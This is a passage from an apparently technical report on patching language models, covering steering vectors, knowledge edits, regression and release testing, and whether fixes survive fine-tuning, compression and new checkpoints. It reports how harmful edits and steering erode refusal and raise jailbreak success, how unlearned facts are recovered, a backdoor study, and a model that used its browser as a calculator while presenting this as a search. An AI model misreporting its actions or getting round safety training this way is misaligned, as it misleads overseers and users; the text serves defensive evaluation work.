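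The same thing happened with a repair for hallucination that was meant to make models trust a supplied document when it contradicts what they remember. Llama 3.1 8B followed the document 35% of the time before steering and 52% to 57% afterward, and its accuracy with no document barely changed. But the steered models had become more faithful to documents in general, including those that were on a related topic and didn't contain the answer. With these documents, Llama's accuracy dropped from 46% to between 21% and 25%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

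### Flattery, morals and politics

Refusal isn't the only behavior that moves. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to hallucinate less, to show less bias or to answer harmful requests, one aim at a time. They measured the effects on 17 datasets in seven areas and summarized the unintended changes as

entanglement = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the scores on dataset i before and after steering, and the sum runs over the n datasets outside the target area. Improvements count as much as losses. An average can also hide a collapse: if one of 16 scores falls by 40 points and the rest don't move, the entanglement is only 10.

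The edits changed social behavior and moral and political judgment the most, whatever their target. Social behavior here includes flattery, favoring certain brands and trying to keep the user talking. The largest changes were above 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5 in the other models, while reasoning changed by less than 2. A developer who relies on reasoning benchmarks can therefore miss the worst damage.

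Some results are hard to explain. Steering Llama to stop contradicting the text it was given also made it answer some harmful requests, agree more with toxic statements about groups of people, and do worse on moral dilemmas. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B to the left politically and Llama to the right. In Qwen2.5-7B, reducing stereotypes in multiple-choice answers could make the model agree with more toxic statements.

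Two precautions limited entanglement. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that open a gate, brought it back down, usually without making the steering less effective. It did badly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts the team had used to set the gate, so the gate opened too often. A gate isn't a reliable safeguard either, because the Llama model that began answering harmful requests had conditional steering.

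### Knowledge edits that erode refusal

Weight edits can weaken refusal too, even when they only correct facts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, used AlphaEdit to put harmless facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 12.3% both before editing and after 500 edits, and rose to 21.0% after 2,000. It then fell to 17.9% after 2,500, possibly because the model was losing general ability. With 1,000 harmless edits, none of the three editors they tested raised the rate by much more than two points, so a few factual corrections are probably not a great risk.

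Harmful edits did far more damage. When 5% of 1,000 edits taught the model to say yes to a harmful question, AlphaEdit raised attack success to 45.0%. If a developer takes corrections from users or outside suppliers, a small share of bad entries could undo much of the model's safety training.

The remedy, also called SAME, adds a push toward refusal to each edit. To find the direction of the push, Wang and colleagues gave the model harmful questions in two versions, one with an instruction to refuse and one with an instruction to answer. They recorded the activations at the last layer they planned to edit and fitted a linear function T that converts the answering activations into the refusing ones. For any activation h, the safety direction is then

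d = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

SAME uses d at both stages of the edit. While searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer, it rewards movement along d. It then chooses the weight change Δ that minimizes

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + ‖Δ‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² − β⟨ΔK, d⟩

where K and V hold the keys and wanted values of the new edits and Kₚ holds keys whose outputs should stay the same. The first three terms make the edit work while keeping it small and local. The last term, which applies only at the last edited layer, rewards a change that pushes the output along d. Setting the derivative to zero shows what it does. Where AlphaEdit's solution contains R, the gap between wanted and present outputs, SAME's contains

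R + (β/2)d

With β at 0.5, as for Llama, the edit asks for the new fact plus a push of length 0.25 toward refusal.

SAME also extends AlphaEdit's null-space projection to protect the outputs for harmful questions the model already refuses, as well as the outputs for encyclopedia text.

When 20% of the edits to Llama were harmful, attack success was 54.1% with AlphaEdit and 31.7% with SAME. With SAME's safety direction switched off, it was 42.0%, so the larger protected sample apparently accounts for about half of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B, attack success was 9.7% before editing, 53.6% with AlphaEdit and 10.6% with SAME. Edits to Llama carried over to paraphrases slightly less often with SAME, which produced the new answer on 89.8% of them, compared with 93.6% for AlphaEdit.

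Even with SAME, attack success on Llama reached 43.7% when half of the edits were harmful. Wang and colleagues also warn that SAME may not stop false information that sounds harmless, such as wrong medical advice, because nothing in the model's activations marks it as malicious.

### Removing the harmful part of a steering vector

Li and Kasneci, two of the researchers behind the audit of steering vectors, tried to repair the vectors themselves. Since subtracting the known refusal direction had helped so little, they had an optimizer search for a better direction to subtract. If r is now this learned direction, with length one, the corrected vector is

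v* = v − (r·v)r

stretched back to the original length of v. They call the method CAST, an abbreviation it unfortunately shares with Conditional Activation Steering.

The search starts from a random r and adjusts it to minimize

L(safety) + λ₁(L(effect) − ε) + λ₂L(false refusal)

The first term measures how much steering lowers the probability of words like "cannot" in the first four tokens of a reply to a harmful request. The second measures how much the corrected vector's effect on the intended trait differs from the original vector's, with a small tolerance ε. The third measures any increase in refusal on harmless requests. Each of the weights λ₁ and λ₂ rises while its condition fails and falls once it holds, so the balance adjusts automatically. For the smaller models, a search takes about 90 minutes on one GPU.

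Li and Kasneci tested this on vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it). The table shows attack success averaged over the three traits and over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
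| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

A safety team might well want to strengthen a model's corrigibility, but steering Llama toward it raised attack success by 18 points. The correction reduced that increase to under 2 points while leaving the intended effect intact. The search used only three of the six kinds of jailbreak, but the correction also worked against the other three.

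The two Qwen models ended up safer than they had been without steering, because the first term keeps rewarding extra refusal even after the side effect is gone. The condition on false refusals keeps this from going too far. False refusals rose by 13 points when Li and Kasneci dropped that condition for the corrigibility vector in Llama, and by 50 points when they dropped both conditions. The harmful part of a vector can therefore be removed, but it isn't fully separate from what makes a model refuse or comply appropriately.

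At a strength of 1.5, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised the success rate of one kind of jailbreak in Llama by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points for the original. Steering Qwen2.5-14B toward the traits lost about a quarter of its intended effect. Llama's scores on school mathematics, which the original vectors had lowered by 6 to 7 points, didn't recover.

The direction to remove also has to be learned separately for each vector. The team averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing a direction learned for that specific vector brought attack success below its original level.

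### What to test when the patch isn't about refusal

A developer who patches a model to reduce flattery, correct factual errors or change the length of answers still has to test how it handles harmful requests, both plain and disguised. The requests should cover every category the developer cares about, and some should use disguises that were not used to build the patch. Judges need to read whole answers, since a harmful one may open with a disclaimer.

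The tests should apply a steering vector at the strength and sign planned for deployment, because reversing the vector can turn a gain in safety into a loss. They should also include harmless requests that look dangerous. With weight edits, the developer needs to repeat the tests as edits accumulate, even if every edit concerns an ordinary fact.

The developer should also compare the patched and unpatched models on flattery, bias, moral and political judgment, and the handling of irrelevant documents, looking at each score separately.

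## Testing a patch before release

Software developers rerun the tests they wrote for earlier versions of a program after every change, a practice called regression testing. If the program fails a test it used to pass, the change has caused a regression. Developers can test a patched language model the same way. But most model tests produce one average score over hundreds or thousands of questions, and that score can stay the same while many of the answers change.

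### Comparing answers one by one

Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A patch then turns 50 of the right answers wrong and 50 of the wrong answers right, so accuracy is 80% both before and after. To see the difference, the developer has to run both versions on the same questions and count each of the four possible outcomes:

| | Right after the patch | Wrong after the patch |
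|---|---|---|
| Right before | 750 | 50 |
| Wrong before | 50 | 150 |

In this paired comparison, 100 answers changed, of which 50 improved and 50 broke. The improvements don't help a customer who relied on an answer that broke.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a study of image recognition, introduced the term "negative flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong. It divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, which gives 5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of questions the old version got right, which gives 6.25%. A developer who reports a regression rate should say which definition they used.

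Negative flips are common in language models. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found many even when the old and new versions differed only in the random seed used in training. In one update of BERT, an early language model, the rate of negative flips was about eight times the gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips in updates that improve a model only slightly.

Patches resemble compression more than they resemble these updates. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and like a patch, it is meant to leave most behavior unchanged. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed models usually scored within 2 points of the originals, though 5% or more of their answers could flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public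 test records and found that the share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers had gone from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

McNemar's test, the standard statistical check on paired results, is used to determine whether the difference between the number of answers that flip from right to wrong and the number that flip from wrong to right is larger than chance would explain. If the two numbers are equal, the p-value is 1, meaning there is no evidence of any net change, even if a third of the answers flipped. The developer therefore also needs the number of regressions, the answers that went from right to wrong.

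### Showing that little has changed

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. Singh recommends equivalence testing. The developer chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points of accuracy, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside it. In the example with 1,000 questions, the interval is

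0 ± 1.645 · √100 / 1,000

or 1.6 points either way, where 100 is the number of flipped answers. The developer could claim that accuracy changed by less than 2 points, but not that it changed by less than 1.

To plan a test, Singh calculates the number of questions n from the share of answers c that are likely to flip and the margin m:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · c / m²

Compression typically flips about 14% of answers on MMLU, so a margin of 2 points requires 2,164 questions and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. These figures are too low to give the 80% chance of passing that Singh intends. Even when two versions are equally accurate, the measured difference can stray too far in either direction, so the chance of passing is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the sample-size formula corrects this and raises the requirement for a 2-point margin to about 3,000 questions.

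Equivalence covers only the average. The patch in the example would pass at a margin of 2 points even with 50 regressions, so the developer should set a separate limit on regressions. Publishing the result for each question would let outsiders check both the average and the regressions. Singh examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. He found none that stated a margin in advance or released the result for each question in the tests behind the claim.

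### Separating real changes from noise

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can flip without any change to the model. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each version of two models the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. For each question, he divided the change in the share of right answers by its estimated standard error and called the change reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

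From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse. Llama's losses were concentrated in physics and Qwen's in law. These shares of better and worse questions are probably somewhat too high, because Cacioli used one standard error for all questions. A change of two answers in ten therefore counts as reliable even on a question that the model gets right half the time, where chance often produces such a change. Most of the changes were much larger, though.

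Cacioli also compared these results with the usual practice of running each question once, with the randomness turned off. For Llama, the single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the flips it showed were not reliable. He estimates that three runs per question are enough for most purposes. A developer could also compare repeated runs of the unpatched model to see how many answers flip without the patch.

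Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried to predict this for six updates of open-weight models, using measures such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' predictions. No measure worked best across tasks and updates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, confidence was fairly good at identifying which of the old model's correct answers had broken, scoring 0.82 to 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. But when a model is in use, nobody knows in advance which old answers were right, and without that information the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

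The researchers also tried sending the 10% of requests predicted to be riskiest back to the old model. Of three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a small set of coding problems. Rerouting fixed some regressions but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Such predictions can't yet replace running the tests.

### The rule of three

For a dangerous fault, the developer wants to see no failures at all, and then needs to know how much a clean result is worth. If a patch fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that fits a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

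(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a patched model passes all n tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3 / n. After 100 clean tests the failure rate could still be 3%, and it takes about 10,000 to rule out a rate above 0.03%. Even that rate may be too high, because a service that received a million such requests a day could fail 300 times a day. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and the developer would need nearly 16,000 tests to support the same claim.

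The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests the model will get. Rewordings of one request aren't independent tests, since a patch that handles one will probably handle most of the others. If a patch passes 1,000 tests that reword just 50 requests, a cautious developer would divide by 50 rather than 1,000 and conclude only that the patch fails on less than 6% of requests. The rule also doesn't account for attackers, who keep trying until they find a wording that works.

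### PatchBench

Canesse and colleagues designed PatchBench to measure damage close to the repaired fault, where general exams have few questions. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts by hand, which left 15,314. They ran these prompts on eight open-weight models, producing 122,512 answers, and used the WildGuard classifier to identify 6,380 that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked.

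Another model compared these answers in pairs and ranked each model's failures by how harmful they were. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 from each, for a total of 400 verified failures. About 39% concern weapons, 36% cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse. The failures differ a lot between models, with 241 prompts appearing for only one model and 68 for two or more.

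Each failure comes with the 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbors described earlier. The correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the patched model refuses. The preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbors that it doesn't refuse. The team tested four steering methods on four small models, and later on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion weights. Each cell gives correction, then preservation:

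| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
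| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

The unsteered models already refused some of the harmful prompts, because a model may answer one wording of a request and refuse another. Every method raised correction but lowered preservation.

CAST on Llama 8B shows how a developer could approve a bad patch by testing only harmful prompts and MMLU accuracy. The 50 failures and their variants make 1,000 harmful prompts, of which the model refused 312 before steering and 815 afterward. MMLU accuracy fell from 68.28% to 68.21%, a net loss of about ten questions in 14,000. But the model also refused about 146 of the 500 harmless neighbors, up from about 14 before the patch. Most of the added refusals were of harmless requests with the same structure as a harmful one, so the gate seems to have opened partly because of a request's structure.

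MMLU also revealed damage that the preservation score did not. On Mistral, AdaSteer preserved 96.0% of the neighbors, but MMLU accuracy fell from 62.0% to 50.2%. The preservation score counts any answer to a harmless question as preserved unless it is a refusal, even if the answer is wrong or garbled.

The differences between the methods are less certain than they appear in the table. Each row is based on only 50 failures, and Canesse and colleagues give no error bars. When they used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large to write the variants and neighbors, AlphaSteer overtook AST on Qwen, with a correction score of 93.3 to AST's 90.9, and CAST's preservation score on Llama 8B fell another ten points, to 60.6. The ranking also depends on the model. AST did by far the most damage to harmless requests on the small models but hardly any on Llama-4-Scout, so results from small models may not carry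 over to large ones.

WildGuard also judged the patched models' answers. Three people checked 202 of its decisions, and it agreed with the majority on 92.6%. It misclassified 11 of 78 real refusals as compliance. At that rate, a patch that refused every harmful prompt would score about 86. AST scored 95.6 on Qwen, so the judge's error rate probably varies between models or methods. Canesse and colleagues may therefore be too confident that its errors affect all methods equally.

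PatchBench also scores the neighborhood of each failure separately, so it doesn't show whether repairing one failure interferes with the repair of another. Canesse and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Scoring the answers that users see

Tests can also exaggerate how well a patch fixes the fault itself. Studies of factual edits often report success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct, one at a time, answers that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, and then tested the edited model as a user would. The average success rate was 38.5%. Two methods lowered the average, but even the best, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, reached only 61%.

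The questions themselves explained little of the gap, because scores also fell on the older sets of edits when the team changed how it tested. Using Llama-3-8B and 3,000 questions, the researchers then looked at four features of the usual tests. The table makes the changes one after another, for FT-M, ROME and WISE, a method that stores edits in a separate memory:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
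| Usual test | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Instructions added to the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| Model writes the answer unaided | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges correctness | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

The usual test uses teacher forcing instead of letting the model write the answer unaided, and it gives partial credit for each matching token. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model adds. One edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another named the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name.

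If a developer cut answers short when testing a safety patch, they would miss harmful answers that open with a disclaimer. They should therefore test with the same instructions, settings and stopping rule as the live service.

Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 edits one after another. The average success rate fell to about 9%. FT-M reached 40%, but most of the other methods were close to zero. The models also kept their answers to only about 21% of unrelated questions. The six methods don't include the newest editors, some of which keep working through many more edits, but their reported success rates need to be checked under the same conditions.

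### A release procedure

The developer should choose the tests, the acceptable losses and the conditions for withdrawal before building the patch, and withhold some of the tests from the people who build it. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to adjust the limits to fit the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have described some of their release steps, but for retrained models and changed prompts, not internal edits.

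Testing starts with cases close to the fault, including variants that the patch should fix and similar cases, or neighbors, that it should leave alone. This also works for faults unrelated to refusal. If the patch reduces flattery, the variants could be weak essays whose writers hope for praise, and the neighbors could be good essays that deserve it. A patched model that criticizes everything would fail on the neighbors. So far this step is a proposal from researchers such as Canesse and colleagues, and neither company's account describes testing on matched harmless neighbors.

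The next step is to test the model's broad abilities, which large developers already do. OpenAI tests each update of its ChatGPT models on mathematics, coding and conversation, and its experts spend time talking to the new model. Developers could also count the test questions that the original model answers correctly but the patched model gets wrong, and decide before testing how large a drop in performance to accept, but these practices are still only proposals.

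Whether testing catches a regression depends on which tests are run. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained of worse results, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

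Every patch then needs the safety tests already described, whatever its purpose. The developer can use the rule of three to work out how many tests the most serious categories need. OpenAI can already block a release based on safety tests, but in early 2025 those tests dealt mostly with malicious users. After the flattery problem, the company said it would also block releases over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

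The developer also has to test the patch together with earlier patches. OpenAI had tested several of the changes in its April 2025 update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but the company suspects that together they made the model flatter people. Anthropic likewise found that its instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Later weight edits can also weaken earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, the first batch initially worked well but became much less effective after the later ones.

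Every fault the developer fixes should stay in the test set permanently. Ten patches can be on or off in 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test, but the developer can test all ten together and then remove one at a time, which takes 11 runs. Anthropic has committed to testing its system prompt this way, line by line, but the method is only a proposal for internal edits.

A developer can test a patch before release by replaying old conversations with the patched model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. A grader model then checks the new answers for misbehavior. In tests with about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2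 classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, close to the 5.4% for actual conversations and far below the nearly 100% for some traditional test sets.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports mixed results. For misbehaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replaying predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts that had caused trouble in the past. But for GPT-5.4 as a whole, replaying was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the replay didn't reproduce the live service closely enough.

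Replaying past conversations should work better for testing a patch than for testing a new model. The developer can run the patched and unpatched models on the same conversations, so any flaw in the replay affects both, and users are unlikely to change what they ask because of a small patch. However, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so developers still need deliberate attacks to find rare and severe faults. Small developers may also lack conversations to replay. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 with its own recent data.

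If the patch passes, the developer releases it to a small, random share of users and compares them with the rest. If a service gets a million relevant requests a day, a trial on 1% of traffic covers 10,000 of them in a day. If none of those fail, and the developer would have noticed a failure, the trial rules out a failure rate above 0.03%. OpenAI runs such trials before its updates, and Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make its coding tool less capable. The trial has to measure the fault itself. OpenAI's trial in April 2025 relied on ratings, preferences and usage, none of which revealed the flattery.

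It also helps to release one change at a time. Anthropic's instruction was the last of three changes that made the coding tool worse in March and April 2026. Each affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in complaints.

Finally, the developer should decide what would make it withdraw the patch. It might do so immediately if the patched model gives a dangerous answer that the unpatched one refuses, or if refusals of harmless requests rise above a set limit. One person should have the authority to withdraw the patch, and the developer should practice removing it beforehand, because OpenAI's rollback in 2025 took about 24 hours even after the company decided on it. Withdrawing the patch brings the old fault back, so the plan needs a substitute, such as a filter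 or a changed prompt. Both companies have withdrawn changes that went wrong, but neither one's account mentions limits set in advance.

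## Whether the fix lasts

An edit works as well after a year as it did on the day of release if nobody changes the model. It can fail when someone fine-tunes the model, edits it again, compresses it to save memory or replaces it with a new checkpoint.

### Fine-tuning

A ROME edit makes one matrix W′ turn the key k into the value v. Suppose that fine-tuning changes that matrix by F, and that changes in earlier layers shift the key by e. The output is then

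(W′ + F)(k + e) = v + W′e + Fk + Fe

The last three terms are errors. Training would correct them if the examples included the edited fact, but a customer's examples rarely do. In the earlier two-entry example for ROME, the key was (1, 0). If fine-tuning moved it to (0.5, 0.9), the key would receive only half of the edit's change.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how often edits were lost across 254 combinations of model, editor and fine-tuning. They inserted up to 10,000 facts and then trained the models on unrelated common-sense questions. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA and DoRA train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the model's own weights fixed. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions. For MEND, one of the editors, the researchers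 reported only DoRA results.

| Editor and model | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 78% | 44% | 45% | 81% |
| MEMIT, Llama2-7B | 51% | 47% | 46% | 10% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99% | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 93% | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama2-7B | 93% | 50% | 52% | 24% |
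| MEND, GPT-J | 68% | – | 50% | – |
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 67% | – | 49% | – |
| MEND, Llama2-7B | 71% | – | 53% | – |
| MEND, Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | – | 63% | – |

Full fine-tuning destroyed most of the edits in Llama2 and almost none in GPT-J, so a developer can't assume that one model's survival rate applies to another. Larger sets of edits were more fragile. With MEMIT on GPT-J, edit success after LoRA fine-tuning was 89% for 100 edits and 67% for 10,000. Training on HotpotQA, which is full of facts, damaged the edits more than training on common-sense questions did.

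Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits later failed, but the counts are inconsistent with their success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J on CounterFact, success fell only from 99.1% to 94.5% after fine-tuning with DoRA, yet they report that 21% of the successful edits failed. Fewer than 1% of the edits had been unsuccessful before fine-tuning, so edits that began to work afterward can't explain the gap.

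AlphaEdit is the method most carefully designed to protect old knowledge, but fine-tuning easily removed its own edits. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because AlphaEdit puts its edits in the null space, whose directions ordinary text barely uses, so the training loss doesn't stop fine-tuning from overwriting them. That seems doubtful, because training changes a matrix mainly along the directions its inputs use. The shift that fine-tuning causes in the keys may matter more. AlphaEdit works with only the small part of a key that lies in the null space, and has to amplify it. If that part is 0.1 and fine-tuning reduces it by 0.05, half of the edit is gone.

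ROME edits faded too. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model had learned in its original training. They removed any fine-tuning text that mentioned either set of facts. Editing cut the model's recall of the original facts to around 80%, and recall stayed there after four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited facts were far less stable. ROME and MEMIT edits were retained worst in three of the four cases, but ROME edits were retained best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits.

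In one case, Wen and Zhang used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it named Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% after the edit, 29.7% after less than half a pass through the fine-tuning data, and 4.9% after 1.2 passes. "Intel" replaced it, not the original answer, "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern, and the model often settled on a common word of the right kind. A developer who checks only whether the old fault has returned could therefore miss that the fix has gone.

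Wen and Zhang think that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many phrasings and spread them over many layers, whereas an edit is stored in one place. When they fine-tuned only the last eight of the model's 48 layers, well away from the edit, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones, but training was slower and the model had less capacity to learn.

Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit on Llama2. Success was 98% after they fine-tuned every layer, but 72% when they left the edited layers alone. This comparison probably contains a mistake, because the figures for fine-tuning every layer (98% with 100 edits and 90.55% with 1,000) are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for GPT2-XL with DoRA. For Llama2 with adapters, the paper elsewhere gives 61–66% with 100 edits and 52–57% with 1,000. Compared with those figures, leaving the edited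 layers alone helped slightly.

Both studies tested only edits to facts. An edit that changes refusal or flattery may be more durable, because it affects many inputs, or less durable, because fine-tuning often changes a model's manner as well as its knowledge.

### Later edits

A second edit can damage the first if their keys overlap. After a ROME edit with key k₁, another with key k₂ and value v₂ changes the first fact's output by

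(v₂ − W′k₂) · (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₁) / (k₂ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

If C is the identity matrix, k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so the first fact receives 60% of a change meant for the second. One such unintended change may do no harm, but the effects of a few hundred accumulate.

*MEMOIR* describes AlphaEdit's projection as protecting earlier edits as well as old knowledge. But *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit works for only up to 3,000 facts edited in sequence.

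Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the failure of edits to the loss of general ability. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of decreasing size. In a pretrained model's matrices, the largest pieces matter most for general abilities and are also sensitive to small disturbances. As edits disrupt these pieces, the edits and the model's other abilities fail together. The team's method, REVIVE, protects the largest pieces and improved both editing and general ability in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

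A developer with a short list of patches can more simply return to the unpatched checkpoint and compute all the patches together each time the list grows. This avoids stacking one change on another, but the developer has to repeat the release tests.

### Compression

Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight leaves only 16 possible values for the weights in each block, and the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If these values are 0.01 apart, an edit that moves a weight from 0.021 to 0.024 disappears, because both round to 0.02. An edit from 0.024 to 0.026 grows from 0.002 to 0.01, because the weight now rounds to 0.03 instead of 0.02.

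If an edit shifts many weights by a tenth of a rounding step, roughly a tenth of them move a whole step when rounded and the rest don't change. The average change is about right, but rounding adds noise that can obscure a small edit. An 8-bit format has 256 values, so its steps are about 17 times finer than those of a 4-bit format, which has 16.

Larger edits should therefore survive compression better. Gu and colleagues found that ROME's edits are fairly large. Some unlearning methods instead change every weight slightly, and those changes seem more likely to be lost. This is a prediction from arithmetic, though. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and Zhang compressed their edited models.

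The safest course is to run the release tests on the compressed file that customers will use. For an activation edit, the developer can extract the direction from the compressed model instead of the original.

### A new checkpoint

If the developer trains the next version from unpatched weights, that version won't contain the patch. Adding the old patch to the new weights isn't reliable, because the editing method computed it for the old model's keys. If training instead starts from the patched weights, the patch is subject to the same risks as in fine-tuning, probably over a much longer run.

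Steering vectors don't transfer dependably either. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion weights, but no single steering intervention worked across a whole model family without breaking the model. This evidence is indirect, because they weren't moving a proven vector from one model version to the next. The honesty vector described earlier did survive light fine-tuning.

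The tests for the fault last longer than the patch. A developer can run them on the new checkpoint before patching it, then drop the patch if the fault is gone or recompute it if the fault remains.

### Hidden or removed

A patch against flattery works if the model stops flattering people, even if it still could. Unlearning has to meet a harder standard because it is meant to keep dangerous or private knowledge from anyone who tries to extract it. If the knowledge is still in the weights, the fix fails if someone finds a way to extract it.

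Sometimes prompts alone can recover information that a model seemed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment on models that appeared, by standard tests, to have forgotten particular facts. Changed questions and strategic prompts recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is the worst case rather than the average, but the recovery didn't require access to the weights.

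Fine-tuning can also bring knowledge back. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. If unlearning had removed the facts, training on one group shouldn't have restored the other.

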